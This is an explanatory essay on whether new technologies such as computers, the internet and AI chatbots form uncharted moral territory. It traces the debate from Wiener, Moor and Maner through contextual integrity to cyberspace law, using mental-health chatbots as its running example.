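# Is AI new moral ground? The uncharted-territory framing from computer ethics to AI ethics

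## What does it mean to call a technology uncharted moral territory?

In the ethics of technology, the uncharted-territory framing is the habit of treating a new technology as a moral domain of its own, in which people have yet to work out what is right and wrong. Philosophers wrote about computers this way in the 1980s and about the internet soon after, and many people now write about artificial intelligence (AI) this way. Critics reply that a technology is usually used within medicine, journalism, banking or some other practice that already has rules, and that those rules apply to the technology too. Much of the dispute depends on what "uncharted" means, because people use the word for several different claims.

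### One chatbot, two descriptions

One example is a chatbot that people consult about depression. Such chatbots are in demand. In *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*, Newton (2026) reported a British Psychological Society poll of 197 practitioners, who had seen a 49% rise within a year in the number of patients turning to AI for support.

If we describe this chatbot by starting from the technology, AI appears to lack the ethics that therapy already has. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started there in a 2025 podcast interview. He observed that the law protects conversations with a therapist or a lawyer, but "we haven't figured that out yet for when you talk to ChatGPT." Quartz reported him adding that "no one had to think about that even a year ago." *AI-Augmented LLMs Achieve Therapist-Level Responses in Motivational Interviewing* (2025),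 a paper on a counselling technique, draws the same contrast. It lists the lack of a comprehensive ethical and legal framework among the risks of using AI for this work, and notes that human therapists have well-defined guidelines and regulations.

One can instead start from the work being done. Anyone who offers advice on depression is working in mental health care, where people already owe their clients duties such as confidentiality and careful diagnosis. Confidentiality is standard 4.01 in the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2010). For diagnosis, Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, describes the standard procedure, differential diagnosis, in which the clinician eliminates possible conditions one by one before settling on any of them. Researchers can hold a chatbot to such duties without waiting for new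 ones. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did this with 137 counselling sessions in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, and *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) scores seven freely downloadable models under headings that include confidentiality and assessment.

The two descriptions fit the same facts but differ in who has to give reasons. If the chatbot is described as AI, whose ethics has yet to be worked out, anyone who wants it to keep secrets has to argue for a rule. If it is described as a newcomer to mental health care, confidentiality is already the rule, and the company that wants to sell the transcripts has to argue for an exception.

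Altman was making a narrower point than the quotation suggests. The law often lets a therapist keep a client's words out of court, and by Altman's account ChatGPT users have no such protection. This is a real gap, and he proposed closing it by applying the same standard of privacy as for therapy. His claim that nobody had needed to think about this is harder to defend, since Iftikhar and colleagues cite 2014 ethical guidance on confidentiality in automated care.

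### Norms and principles

A norm is a standard for what people should or should not do in a given situation. It may be a law, a clause in a professional code or an unwritten custom. A contextual norm is one that people have established in a particular area of life, such as medicine or journalism. Mussgnug includes best practices, requirements for evidence and standards of excellence as well as ethical rules, so differential diagnosis and confidentiality are both contextual norms of psychiatry. Established norms can still change. The American Psychological Association is rewriting its code, and the programme for its August 2026 convention, APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*, includes a discussion of a draft between the task force and members.

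Brey (2000) distinguishes applied ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with particular areas of conduct, from theoretical ethics, which deals with general aspects of morality. Medical ethics is a branch of applied ethics, and so is computer ethics as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* defines it.

Principlism is an approach to applied ethics that starts from a short list of general principles and works towards cases. The best-known list comes from medicine, where Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. Such principles are much more general than the norms of a practice. The psychologists' code contains both. It opens with five general principles, including integrity and justice, which the association describes as aspirations and does not enforce. It then sets out enforceable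 standards, such as the requirement that psychologists work within the limits of their competence. Integrity and justice don't help much in deciding whether a chatbot should tell a user that she has bipolar disorder, but the standard on competence bears on that question much more directly.

### Three claims under one phrase

Someone who calls a technology uncharted moral territory may be making any of three claims. The no-rules claim is that no existing norm covers what the technology makes possible. The new-issues claim is that it raises moral questions that did not exist before. The own-ethics claim is that it needs its own principles, theory or field of study. Any of these can be true without the other two, but people easily move from one to another. In *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, the philosopher Deborah Johnson describes a common argument that if the issues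 are unique, computing needs a new field and new courses, and if they are not, ordinary ethics courses will do.

When mainframe computers were first introduced, Johnson recalls, no formal policy or law stopped people from reading the files stored on them. It also wasn't obvious that the files were private, since the machines were mostly in businesses, government offices and universities. But whether you may go through other people's papers is an old question, and people answered it for mainframes with some laws, some office policies and a few settled habits, without needing a new moral theory.

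The more specific the rule one looks for, the more often it will be missing. Maner's *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* (1996) gives the example of badly designed keyboards, which cause clerical workers chronic injuries. Maner treats employers' policy on long-term typing as an open question, but thinks employers clearly should not make people use equipment that is likely to injure them seriously. A general rule against harming employees therefore already applied, although no rule mentioned keyboards. The claim that a technology has no rules is easy to make if only rules that name the technology count. The American Psychological Association's *Ethics Code* guards against that kind of reading by stating that its standards are not exhaustive and that conduct is not ethical or unethical merely because they do not address it.

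Sometimes a rule exists and people stop applying it. Müller (2022) recounts in *The History of Digital Ethics* that the Prussian postal order of 1712 protected the privacy of letters. Such protection is still law today, but email often falls outside it, although no legislature explicitly decided that it should. Anyone who looks only at present practice may mistake this gap for uncharted territory.

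For a new issue amid plenty of rules, software is the usual example. Patent, copyright and trade-secret law all existed long before the first program, but nothing with a program's characteristics had ever been a candidate for ownership. Was it the expression of an idea, like a novel? A process for changing the inside of a machine? A series of mental steps that nobody should own? Lawyers and judges settled the matter by extending the law of property, and in doing so, Johnson argues, they partly decided what software was. (Johnson also counts this as a gap in policy, so it is not a pure case.)

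Maner gives a purer example. A programmer at a bank takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 accounts and has $6,000 at the end of the year, but no customer has lost enough to care about. Maner calls this a kind of stealing that requires no taking. Arguably, the case could not have come up before computation became almost free, but banks presumably have rules against it.

The own-ethics claim can also stand alone, as it does in medical research. Two founding statements of research ethics were responses to abuse. The Nuremberg Code came out of the experiments on prisoners in German concentration camps, and the Belmont Report came out of the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Research got its own principles because researchers had violated ones everybody already shared, such as the duty not to injure or deceive people in their care, and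 not because an invention had raised a new moral question.

"Its own ethics" can also mean several things. It may mean only a code of conduct or a university course. *Foundational issues in information ethics* (Himma, 2007) collects the stronger claims that philosophers have made in calling computer ethics unique. One is that even a perfectly intelligent observer could not resolve some problems of computing with existing ethical theories. A weaker version is that the theories could resolve these problems, but we lack the analogies that would show us how to apply them. Another claim is that computers might have a moral property that no other non-living artefact has, such as moral standing. The most extreme is that the concepts of obligatory, permissible and good do not apply to some acts with computers, though Himma sees little reason to believe it. An argument that programmers need an ethics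 course does not support any of these stronger claims.

Critics have made equally sweeping claims. *On the Nonexistence of Computer Ethics* (1990) held that there is no such subject and that computers should be of no particular interest to moral theorists. One could accept this and still think that the company urgently needs a policy on who may read whose files. Maner, who argued strongly that computing raises new issues, admitted that after twenty years the people working on them had not assembled enough core issues to define a field.

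Brown University's *New study* (2025) reports that the researchers who judged chatbots by existing professional codes also want new ethical, educational and legal standards for them, reflecting the quality and rigour of care that human psychotherapy requires. These positions are consistent because the researchers reject the no-rules claim while making a modest own-ethics claim.

### Contextual integrity

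Saying that a chatbot has "entered" mental health care is only a metaphor until we can specify which norms apply there and what would count as breaking one. For norms that govern personal information, there is a worked-out method, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls contextual integrity in *Privacy in Context*, an essay that shares its title with her 2009 book.

A context, in this sense, is a structured social setting such as health care, education or the marketplace. It has roles (patient, nurse, receptionist), norms for the people in those roles, and purposes. The roles and norms make little sense without the purposes. Nissenbaum imagines a visitor from outer space who sends home a report that nobody there would understand, because it describes everything people do in a hospital but leaves out that they are trying to relieve illness.

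In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum writes that a complete norm of information flow must specify the sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information may pass. It may be consent, or confidentiality, which forbids the recipient to pass the information on. Under oath in a courtroom, the condition is closer to compulsion. Between friends it includes reciprocity, which patients do not expect of their doctors. The other four elements matter as much. For example, a bank's personnel officer should not ask a job candidate about marital status, but the question is appropriate on a date.

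In a therapist's office, the client is the sender, the therapist is the recipient, and the subject is mostly the client, though sometimes a family member. The information concerns symptoms and personal history, and it is shared in confidence. If the client types the same information into an app, a company receives it. If the company then shares it for targeted marketing, as Mussgnug reports some mental health apps do, the information has a new recipient and is no longer confidential. We can see these changes by comparing the two flows point by point, without a theory of what AI is or a ruling on whether the data are "public" or "private".

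The comparison can reveal changes that a cruder test misses, such as how electronic road tolls affect the privacy of drivers who are already in public. Nissenbaum points out that the collector who took cash did not know who the drivers were, and could at best remember a car's colour and roughly when it passed. The electronic tag sends an identifying number to a central database of past trips and credit card details, which many other people may be able to see.

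Nissenbaum calls a mismatch of this kind "a warning signal", a reason to be suspicious of a change and look into it, but it does not yet show that anyone has done wrong. In the essay, she calls a breach a violation of contextual integrity only if it is unjust, while in a passage from the book, reproduced on the website of the research-network organisation Internet2, she counts any breach as a violation. Mussgnug uses the term "prima facie violation", meaning one that holds at first sight but that further reasons may cancel, which fits how the method works.

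The further reasons come from two sets of questions. The first applies to any practice: whom it harms, whom it benefits, and how it affects freedom, fairness or security. The second is about how the old norm served the purposes of its context. Medical confidentiality protects the individual patient, but it also encourages people with stigmatised illnesses to see a doctor, which benefits everyone when the illness is infectious. The purposes of a context also explain why a norm can be right in one place and wrong in another. Citizens vote in secret so that each has an equal voice, while their representatives vote openly because accountability arguably matters more in a parliament than protection from pressure.

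A new practice should override an established norm when it serves the context's own values and purposes better than the norm did. Suppose a counselling app kept full transcripts so that a clinician could check them for missed signs of suicide risk. Therapy clients don't normally expect a third person to read a verbatim record of their sessions, so the practice should raise concern. The company might still show that the checking makes care safer and that clients who know about it still speak freely. It could hardly justify selling the transcripts to advertisers in the same way.

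This approach favours past practice, as Nissenbaum partly concedes. It also works best in old, well-understood settings. In newer ones, such as web search, one must first determine what the context is. This is especially hard for a general-purpose chatbot that people use as a therapist one evening and a life coach the next. How serious the difficulty is depends on how often a technology creates settings unlike any before.

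Mussgnug extends the method from information to contextual norms of every kind, with the same presumption that people must justify departing from them. Mussgnug argues that the opposite habit, treating each new technology as if no moral norms yet applied to it, has been "a persistent undercurrent" in the philosophy of technology, from computer ethics through internet ethics to some prominent strands of AI ethics today. Mussgnug's history begins in the 1980s with the philosopher James Moor, who defended computer ethics as a distinct field and argued that computers keep producing policy vacuums, situations in which the rules for using them are missing or inadequate.

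## Did computers need an ethics of their own?

Moor described the policy vacuum in a 1985 essay. By then, people had been writing about the ethics of computing for more than thirty years, American computer scientists had a code of conduct, and the United States had a privacy law that drew substantially on a government report about computers.

### Before 1985

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces computer ethics to Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who helped develop early computers during the Second World War. In books published from 1948 onwards, Wiener discussed automation and unemployment, the responsibilities of computer professionals, and computers for people with disabilities. Hardly anyone followed this up at the time. Wiener never explained his method, so Terrell Bynum, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, reconstructed it from the examples. On this account, Wiener clarified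 vague terms and then tried to settle the case with his society's existing laws, rules and practices. If these fell short, he turned to general principles of justice, but still looked for an answer that fitted local tradition. If Bynum is right, computer ethics began with a presumption in favour of existing norms.

Donn Parker, who studied computer crime, published "Rules of Ethics in Information Processing" in 1968 in a journal of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society of computer scientists. The ACM already had guidelines for professional conduct from 1966, and it adopted a fuller code in 1972. Parker later recalled that people entering a computer centre seemed to leave their ethics at the door, which suggests that they already had ethics but didn't apply them there.

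In 1977 Parker asked professionals from several fields to judge 47 short cases. In one, a police clerk regularly sends a company the arrest records of its new employees as a favour. Maner (1996), in *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, reports that nine of the 33 people who analysed it saw no ethical issue. Parker took the disagreement across his cases as evidence that there was no such subject as computer ethics. Gotterbarn and Rogerson (1997), in *Computer Ethics*, reply that he ignored the many cases on which people had agreed and kept only the most divisive ones for his next book. A split vote is also poor evidence that rules are missing, because the nine may not have known, or not have cared, that police records are confidential.

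Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, came to the subject through his chatbot ELIZA, which he described in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Some psychiatrists saw programs of this kind as a step towards automated treatment, and one group imagined a computer handling several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that computers should not replace people in work that depends on respect, understanding and love, including psychotherapy. He judged the machine by what therapy requires, as Iftikhar and colleagues did almost fifty years later with counsellors' codes.

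Computers did prompt new rules for personal records. In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, which concluded that existing law protected people poorly against the misuse of their records. The committee proposed a code of fair information practice that would ban secret systems of personal records. People would be able to find out what was in their records and get mistakes corrected, and organisations would need their consent to use information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. Congress put much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which applies to federal agencies. A 1970 statute already covered credit bureaus, but most other private companies remained outside these laws, so Moor could point to a real gap on this subject.

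### Moor's argument

In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor argues that computers are revolutionary because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do any activity that can be described in terms of inputs, outputs and the logical steps between. He rejects some other explanations because they also fit ordinary tools. Pencils are cheap and plentiful too, and one could say that electric can openers have also become smaller, faster and easier to use.

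Moor argued that because logic applies everywhere, people would end up using computers nearly everywhere, and that this would transform many activities and institutions. He expected two stages, as in the Industrial Revolution. At first, people would treat the computer as a tool for a standard job and ask how well it did the job. Later, it would become part of the activity, and they would start asking what the activity is. In the 1984 US presidential election, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. Moor thought the question had shifted from how efficiently computers count votes in a fair election to what a fair election is. He expected similar questions about money, work and education.

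The last step in Moor's argument goes from transformed institutions to missing rules. Computers give people new choices, and Moor observes that policies for these choices are often missing or seem inadequate. He calls this a policy vacuum. It often comes with a conceptual muddle, which is uncertainty about what kind of thing one is dealing with and therefore which rules fit it. Moor concludes that computer ethics is a field of substantial practical importance because computers will keep producing both problems.

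The last step is the weakest, because most rules are general. A law against fraud doesn't list the instruments people might use to commit it, so a new instrument leaves no gap in the law. Moor's definition also covers two very different situations, one in which no policies exist and one in which existing policies only seem inadequate. The no-rules claim is true in the first, but in the second there may be plenty of rules, and people can argue about whether they are good enough. The election example is of the second kind. American states already restricted campaigning near polling places, and people could ask whether the reason for those restrictions also applied to broadcasters.

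Even a conceptual muddle depends on existing rules. In *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics* (1998), which began as a 1996 keynote address, Moor asks whether a supervisor may read a subordinate's email. Is the email more like correspondence on company stationery or a private phone call? The comparison helps only because offices already had different norms for letters and phone calls.

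Moor limited his argument about policy vacuums. If a burglar steals office equipment that happens to include computers, the theft is a matter for ordinary law and ethics. Ethical theory is still needed to determine what is good, what rights people have and what counts as an impartial point of view. Moor adds that many ethical disputes turn out to be disagreements about facts. In the later address he names core values that practically all human beings share, including life, happiness, freedom and knowledge, and uses them to judge new policies. He also accepts that other fields have policy vacuums. Medical technology, for example, left doctors unsure what policy to follow for brain-dead patients. In his view, computing differs because it keeps producing so many such situations.

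Moor's second argument does not depend on any prediction about a computer revolution. People cannot see most of what a computer does, and this invisibility allows abuse. Teenagers from Milwaukee broke into a hospital, a bank and a nuclear weapons laboratory from their home computers. A Texas oil company kept losing bids for drilling rights in Alaska until it found that a rival was tapping its data lines. A programmer moved the fractions of a cent left over from interest calculations into his own account. Moor calls the last case "an ordinary case of stealing" and says the open question is which policy would best detect and prevent it. So "policy" in his essay covers safeguards as well as moral rules, and a bank can lack the safeguards even when everyone in it knows that stealing is wrong.

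This makes Moor an awkward starting point for Mussgnug's history. Moor rarely gives a case in which nobody had any idea what was right, though he says that email and the internet raised questions that had never come up before, and he wanted a separate discipline for the ethics of computing.

### Who owned a computer program in 1985?

Moor's main example is software, which Johnson also uses. He asks whether a program is property and, if so, what kind. He also asks whether a machine-readable program is a copy of a human-readable one.

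American lawyers had worked on these questions for some time. In 1908 the Supreme Court refused to treat piano rolls as copies of the music on them because, as Moor recounts in the later address, people could not read the rolls. Programmers met the same obstacle in the 1960s. They wanted to protect the version of a program in the machine, but they submitted printouts for copyright protection because people could read them. The Copyright Office began to register programs in 1964, with some doubt about whether it should.

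Congress then set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU), whose final report in 1978 recommended copyright for programs. One commissioner, the novelist John Hersey, dissented, arguing that a program in its working form is part of a machine and communicates nothing to a human reader. The conceptual muddle that Moor named in 1985 was therefore already on the public record.

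In 1980 Congress followed the recommendation by adding a definition of "computer program" to the Copyright Act and allowing the owner of a copy to duplicate it to run it or keep a backup. The courts then had to decide what kinds of code copyright could cover. Franklin, which sold Apple-compatible computers, had copied Apple's operating system and argued that copyright could not cover code that only a machine reads, code stored in a chip, or any operating system. In *Apple v. Franklin* (1983), a federal appeals court held that copyright could cover all three.

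Much of the law on software was still unsettled in 1985. Nobody knew how far copyright reached beyond a program's literal code, to its structure or the look of its screens. As late as 1996, the Supreme Court split evenly on whether copyright covered a spreadsheet program's menu commands. Patent law was unclear too. The court had refused a patent on a method for converting numbers in 1972, but in 1981 it allowed one on a method of curing rubber that used a program.

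So software ownership was a vacuum in the strict sense for a few years at most, when the first programs had no clear legal status. By the time Moor wrote, Congress and the courts had answered his question about machine-readable copies, and the remaining dispute was about how far to extend existing law. One can fairly reply that Moor was asking how we ought to think about software, which no court can settle, but anyone who defends him this way has to give up the claim that there were no rules.

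### Maner's search for a unique issue

Walter Maner went further than Moor. While teaching medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia in 1976, he noticed that the problems in his course often changed when computers were involved. Some problems seemed to him entirely new. He named the subject "computer ethics" and recalled that it was hard to persuade anyone the phrase was not an oxymoron.

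His 1996 paper ranks six reasons for studying computer ethics, from weakest to strongest:

1. It will make us behave like responsible professionals.
2. It will teach us to avoid abuse and catastrophes.
3. Computing keeps creating temporary policy vacuums.
4. Computing permanently transforms some ethical issues.
5. Computing creates novel ethical issues.
6. The novel and transformed issues are numerous and coherent enough to define a field.

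Maner rejects the first two. Knowing what is right doesn't reliably make people do it, and horror stories show students what to avoid without giving them anything to imitate. He accepts the third, Moor's, with reservations. Policy vacuums are temporary, so anyone who studies them has a subject that keeps changing, and some practical problems may come from rules that clash, in which case more rules won't help. His example for the fourth is encryption. People used to worry that privacy was eroding, and now they also worry that computers give criminals impenetrable privacy.

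Maner, who named the field, offers the sixth only as a "theoretical possibility", because after fifteen years it still lacked a "critical mass" of core issues. One of his explanations is that the field was young: "Much of its intellectual geography remains uncharted." Here "uncharted" describes a discipline whose scholars had not yet agreed on its subject matter, not a lack of norms among programmers and banks. When Maner revised the paper in 1999, he changed fifteen years to twenty and dropped the sentence about geography.

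Most of the paper defends the fifth reason. Maner counts an issue as unique to computing if it essentially involves computer technology, exploits some unique property of that technology, and would not have arisen without it. He also allows a weaker version of the third condition, in which the issue would have arisen but in a very different form. To show that a case qualifies, he tries to show that it has no satisfactory analogy outside computing. A satisfactory analogy has to involve some other machine, and our moral intuitions about it have to carry over easily to the computer case.

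Maner's argument depends heavily on the requirement that the analogy involve a machine. He argues, for example, that copying software differs from theft because the owner keeps a perfectly good original, and he rejects the comparison with photocopiers because their copies degrade. But a printer who pirated a novel in 1800 also left the author with the manuscript, which is why the law dealt with him under copyright rather than as a thief. Maner looks for a comparable device because his test requires one, but the relevant comparison is with an existing legal category.

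### Half a cent at a time

The same thing happens with his example of the programmer who makes $6,000 a year by taking half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts. Besides the low cost of the 1.2 million transfers a year and the small loss to each customer, Maner finds it unusual that the scheme runs by itself once it is in place.

Maner proposes as an analogy a heating-oil dealer who keeps back one cup from every delivery. By spring the dealer has a few gallons, which may not even pay for the accurate meters he would need. Maner concludes that the analogy fails. It does fail as a comparison of profits, but we can see that the dealer cheated his customers without knowing whether he made a profit, and that judgement readily applies to the bank.

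We can find better analogies if we don't require them to involve a machine. People used to clip coins, shaving silver from the edges and then spending the coins at face value. Whoever accepted a clipped coin lost very little, but English law treated clipping as treason for centuries. Philosophers had also discussed wrongs that nobody notices. In a 1975 paper, Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch by each taking a single bean from every plate. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but together they leave the villagers hungry. Coin clipping is the closer match to the bank case, since half a cent a month never adds up to much for any customer.

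Existing embezzlement law may already cover the case. Embezzlement is taking property that someone has entrusted to you, and US federal law has a specific provision for bank employees who take money from the bank or money in its care. The provision does not require that any customer suffer a noticeable loss. Legally, a deposit is a debt that the bank owes to the customer, so a prosecutor can say that one employee took $6,000 from one bank. Maner therefore seems to misdescribe the crime when he worries that prosecutors would have to bring several million counts of petty theft.

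Such thefts are still hard to solve in practice. Maner cites Parker's observation that victims who have lost so little won't put much effort into solving the crime, and that investigators often can't afford to uncover all of it. Maner also mentions a bank employee in Ontario who took $70,000 this way from the customers of one branch. Banks needed new audits because of such cases, but the existing view of stealing already covered them.

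Maner's example about disability is harder to dismiss. A man who is paralysed below the neck wants to use a computer. Engineers can give him a head-controlled pointer or voice input, and Maner argues that we owe him this because computers are so easy to adapt, whereas nobody owes him a bicycle he can ride. The duty depends on a property of computers, so nobody had it before computers existed. Even so, it looks like a new application of an old principle. We should include people when we can easily do so, and computers greatly increased what we can easily do.

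### Old norms and new cases

Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist who helped write the ACM's 1992 code of ethics, thought that people were calling far too many things computer ethics. He argued that a murder does not become a matter of medical ethics just because the murderer used a scalpel. Maner ends his paper with a related puzzle from Gotterbarn, which asks why there should be computer ethics when the printing press, the locomotive and the telephone also changed society and none of them has an ethics of its own.

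Moor answers that no other technology has had an impact of such scope, depth and novelty. This may well justify more courses and research. But the printing press did get rules, namely copyright, libel law and journalists' codes. People attached those rules to publishing and reporting, and hardly any of them concern the machine itself. We can't tell from how widely a technology spreads whether its rules should cover the technology or the activities it spreads into.

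Gotterbarn's alternative was professional ethics, meaning the standards that people who build computer systems should meet. Gotterbarn (2001) describes a programmer who wrote software to move a heavy X-ray device up and down a pole. The program worked as specified. One day a technician told a patient to get off the table and then set the device to table height. The patient had not heard, and the device crushed him to death. Gotterbarn blames a habit of treating programming like a crossword, where one's responsibility ends when the puzzle is solved. A programmer who had thought about patients might have made the program require confirmation before lowering the device that far. The harm came partly from people believing that ethics had nothing to do with their work, which is close to what critics of the uncharted-territory framing fear.

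Professional ethics cannot be the whole of computer ethics, though Gotterbarn came close to saying it was in his early papers. Floridi and Sanders (2002), in *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, object that privacy, security and access to information affect everyone, and that calling every citizen a computing professional would make the term meaningless. Maner instead objected that training students to conform to professional norms was indoctrination, however reasonable the norms might be.

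Deborah Johnson had argued with Maner about this question since the late 1970s, when they were colleagues. In her 1985 textbook, she also used the word "uncharted," writing that computers force us "to apply ordinary moral norms in uncharted realms." In this sentence, only the realms are new. She later compared the issues to new species of an old genus. Privacy, harm and responsibility are familiar issues, but the computer adds a feature that makes existing norms harder to apply.

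Johnson explains how this can happen by looking at what physically takes place when people act. An email, unlike speech, lasts unless someone makes an effort to delete it. Shopping at an automated store creates a lasting record that a cash purchase would not, and others can combine that record with more records. Our norms for conversation and shopping developed when these activities usually left no lasting record. People may follow those norms exactly and still lose something that the norms used to protect or never needed to protect.

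Johnson rejects what she calls the traditionalist account, on which we simply apply existing norms. She grants that it describes much of what people do, and that drawing on experience makes sense. Her first objection is that applying norms is not mechanical. We have to decide what a thing is before we can tell which norm fits, and such decisions often contain moral choices that nobody notices. An email might be like a postcard, a letter or a phone call, and each comparison implies a different degree of privacy. Moor would add that the old category may change in the process, or as he puts it, "the novelty of the species sometimes infects the genus!" Copyright, for example, came to cover things that look more like inventions than literature.

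Johnson's second objection is that if we always copy old arrangements onto a new technology, we assume they were ideal and miss chances to improve on them. A norm can therefore apply to a new technology and still deserve replacement. Many early programmers saw that everyone could have a copy of a program without the first owner losing it, and they hoped for something better than ordinary property. Johnson thinks that anyone deciding how to regulate software should at least have considered that possibility.

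Someone who defends existing norms can accept both points, as long as the reformer has to give reasons. The free software movement illustrates this. Its best-known licence, which Richard Stallman published in 1989, lets anyone copy and change a program, and requires those who pass it on to grant others the same freedom. This arrangement was new and had a moral purpose, but it is enforceable only because programs are under copyright, so the reformers relied on the rule they disliked.

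Herman Tavani, a philosopher who reviewed the debate in 2002, found a gap in the argument for uniqueness. A technology may have unique features and raise ethical issues without any of those issues being unique. Maner's first example shows this gap. On 19 September 1989, a hospital computer system in Washington collapsed because it counted the days since the start of 1900 in a unit of memory that could hold no number above 32,767, and that day was number 32,768. Maner points out that a car's engine keeps running when its odometer passes its limit. The way the system failed may have been peculiar to computers, but the hospital's duty to keep treating patients when equipment fails also applies when the power goes out.

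Tavani also thought that both sides were wrong to assume that computer ethics needed unique issues to justify itself. Maner had based the field's right to exist on its having a unique domain, but this was unnecessary, because issues in computing can be philosophically interesting and deserve attention whether or not they are unique.

### Did computing need a new theory?

Some philosophers wanted a new ethical theory as well as a new field. Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska argued in 1996 that the theories of Jeremy Bentham and Immanuel Kant were responses to the printing press, and that the computer revolution would likewise produce a new ethical theory, one that would hold worldwide. Gotterbarn and Rogerson read her as saying that the older theories become less and less relevant as computers change the world. They find her argument weak because she rejects Kant's ethics for global use on the grounds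 that it comes from the West and not everyone accepts it, but a theory can be correct without everyone accepting it. They similarly object that Maner moves from unique situations to the need for new moral principles without showing that the old principles fail.

Gotterbarn and Rogerson call the phrase "computer ethics is unique" a conceptual muddle, a term they borrow from Moor. The phrase can have an evolutionary meaning, that computers have changed the moral landscape and we have to work hard to remap it with traditional ethics, or a revolutionary one, that traditional ethics no longer works as a guide. They accept the evolutionary claim for some particular decisions but think that nobody has demonstrated the revolutionary one.

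Floridi and Sanders sort the debate into five positions. They assign Parker the "no resolution" approach, which holds that the problems have no solution and the subject has no foundation, and Gotterbarn the professional approach. They label Maner's position radical because it calls for a unique discipline to deal with unique issues, and Johnson's conservative because it treats computer ethics as a branch of applied ethics that existing theories can handle. The fifth position, which they call innovative, is their own.

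They argue against Maner that none of his examples is uncontroversially unique, and that a unique topic would not make the discipline that studies it unique. Abortion, for example, is a very specific problem, but medical ethicists discuss it using general theories. They argue against Johnson that her species metaphor hides the disagreement. A new species of moral problem might differ so much from older ones that the old theories fail, or so little that nothing interesting follows. She also doesn't say which of the old theories we should apply, and she asks what ethics can do for computing without asking what computing might do for ethics.

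Floridi and Sanders propose information ethics. Most moral theories concentrate on the person who acts or on the action. Environmental ethics gives more weight to whatever the action affects, and extends moral concern from human beings to all living things. Floridi and Sanders extend it further, to everything that exists, which they describe as information. They hold that every "information object" has some minimal claim to respect, although other considerations can override it. The basic evil in their theory is the destruction or impoverishment of such objects, which they call entropy, and an act is good or bad according to how it affects the whole environment of information.

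In this paper, Floridi and Sanders doubt that merely adapting older theories is enough. Their main reasons are that nobody predicted the problems of computing and that people perceive them as radically new. (Floridi argues the point at more length elsewhere.) These reasons are weak. Nobody predicted the half-cent theft either, and the law of embezzlement dealt with it. People are also poor judges of novelty in their own time, as the history of software ownership suggests.

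Even if information ethics is right, it is an odd candidate for an ethics of computers because it also covers rivers, paintings and people. Computing would have prompted its discovery but would be only a small part of its subject. Floridi and Sanders accept that it is "not immediately useful to solve specific" problems in computer ethics, and call this a drawback of having a theoretical foundation. One such problem was whether copyright covered an operating system, which the judges in *Apple v. Franklin* decided using the Copyright Act.

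## Was the internet a place without rules?

Moor and Maner wrote about computers as machines that people use. As the internet reached the public in the 1990s, many people began to describe it as a place called cyberspace. That made it easier to believe that no rules applied, since a new place might lie outside every country's laws.

### Cyberspace as a separate place

On 8 February 1996 President Clinton signed a telecommunications act that included penalties for putting indecent material online where children could reach it. John Perry Barlow, who had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation to defend civil liberties online, replied the same day with *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (Barlow, 1996). He told the world's governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace. Their legal concepts of property, expression and identity did not apply there, he wrote, because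 those concepts were based on matter and cyberspace contained none.

Barlow nevertheless thought that people online already had rules. He complained that governments knew nothing of the ethics and "unwritten codes" that kept order among users, and he hoped to build further solutions on the Golden Rule. He also accused the United States of repudiating its own Constitution. The Supreme Court largely agreed in 1997, and gave Barlow much of what he wanted by applying the First Amendment, a rule from 1791, to strike down the restrictions on indecent material.

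In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) gave four reasons why laws normally follow borders. (This is the lawyer David Johnson, not the philosopher Deborah Johnson.) A government can enforce its law on its own territory, conduct there mostly affects people nearby, those people have the best claim to make the rules, and travellers who cross a border know that different rules apply. They argued that the internet undermines all four. A website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than a website in Belgium does. Minnesota's attorney general had claimed authority over foreign gambling sites that Minnesotans could open, and by the same reasoning Singapore or Iraq could regulate American companies. Every site would then be subject to every country's laws.

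The problem Johnson and Post describe is mostly too many rules. They proposed to treat cyberspace as a distinct place, with screens and passwords as its border, and to let its users and operators make the rules. Governments would defer to those rules unless they seriously harmed people who never went there. Even this argument for a separate law of cyberspace relied on two old ideas in existing law about sharing authority. One is comity, the respect that courts in one country show for the official acts of another. The other is delegation, by which governments let churches, clubs and stock exchanges govern much of their own business.

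### The law of the horse

Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, rejected the law of cyberspace as a separate subject at a University of Chicago conference. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996) recalled a dean who was proud that his law school offered no course on the law of the horse. Many cases concern people who buy horses, race them or get kicked by them, but Easterbrook argued that students should study the general law of property, contracts and injuries to understand those cases. He wanted lawyers to treat computer networks the same way, by developing a sound law of intellectual property and then applying it to them.

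Easterbrook did not think that existing law was sound yet. Even for an older technology like the photocopier, it was unclear how far researchers could copy journal articles. He also thought that some rights were missing. Anyone could register a famous name as a web address, and during the 1996 presidential campaign clinton96.org led to a satire of the Clinton campaign. So even the best-known critic of cyberspace law found a policy vacuum, which he proposed to fill by creating property rights in such names, drawing on trademark law.

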